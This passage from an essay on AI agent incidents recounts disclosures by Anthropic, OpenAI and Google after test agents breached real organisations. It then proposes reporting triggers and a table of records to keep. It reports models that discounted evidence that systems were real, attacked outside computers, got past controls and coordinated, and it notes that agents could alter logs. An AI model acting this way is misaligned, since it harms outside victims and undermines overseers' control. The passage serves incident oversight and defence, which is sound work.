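On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A wrong setting had left test environments connected to the internet. Like OpenAI, Anthropic informed the Commission before it told the public.

By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, and it described all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were working in a simulation. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

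OpenAI's agents had to get past controls, and some of that activity set off alerts. Anthropic's models could reach the internet from the start, so an alarm that detects only escape attempts might not have gone off. A company can guard against this with little effort by checking before each test that the environment cannot reach an outside address, and by having an alarm for any outgoing connection.

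Anthropic also published an assessment of the models' conduct, rightly, instead of blaming only the wrong setting. A company that records such an event as a networking mistake will fix the network but learn nothing about a model that attacks a stranger's computer when it has reason to think the computer is real. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake on 5 July, when they repaired the server but overlooked the agents' coordination.

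Google was slower than both to disclose what had happened. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. When another organisation runs the test, the contract should state who stops it, who keeps the logs and who tells the victims, or each may assume that the other will.

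### What a report on an agent incident should contain

No common disclosure standard appears to have followed. In late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Two months later, Fischer and Presta found that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

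Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on what others could learn from an event. A developer would report behaviour that was unexpected, showed advanced capability in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safeguards, even if the model was unreleased and nobody was hurt. It could send a short notice while still containing the problem and a full report afterwards. Agencies would have the power to request more information, and would pass on warnings to companies that use the same vulnerable software. Existing state laws require a report to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

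But words like "unexpected" leave a developer room to argue. Agents in tests do odd things every day, and a company could honestly disagree with a regulator about which were surprising. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised action by an agent on a system the developer does not own. That would cover Hugging Face, the wikis, the Medicare portal and the Anthropic and Google cases, and nobody would have to decide first whether a model had been deceptive. To keep the number of reports manageable, a developer could report actions with the same cause together. Events that stay inside the company, like the one on 27 June, could go into a confidential quarterly count. Arnold and Llerena support periodic reports for similar reasons, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them.

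Their article also lists questions that the first announcement of the break-in left open. A developer can answer them only if it has kept the right records, so the questions suggest what to log:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How hard was it to leave the test environment? | Network settings and permissions at the time, with every later change |
| Did the task push the agents towards this behaviour? | Instructions, scoring rules and whether anyone had ever solved the task |
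| How did the model differ from the public one? | Exact version, and which safeguards were off |
| Were there earlier signs? | Every alert about the same test or server, including closed ones, with the reason for closing them |
| How fast did the company respond? | Times of the alert, first human look, decision to stop and actual stop |
| Who else did it affect, and when did they hear? | Outgoing connections, accounts used, posts made and notices sent |
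| Is it safe to resume? | Name of the person who approved the restart, and the evidence that person saw |

The developer also needs a full record of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning and their messages to each other. It should store a copy where the agents have no access, because an agent that takes over a server may be able to change the logs on it. Privacy is less of an obstacle than with customers' chats, since most of these records come from tests without users. The records may still contain stolen passwords or working attack methods, so few people should be able to open them.

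Companies need to keep these records longer than they might expect. Nightingale found the wiki messages in late August, about three months after the first one. If OpenAI had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it would have had nothing from May or June to give the moderator or the AI Office if either had asked that week. Keeping the logs for a year would give outsiders time to notice the damage and work out whom to ask.
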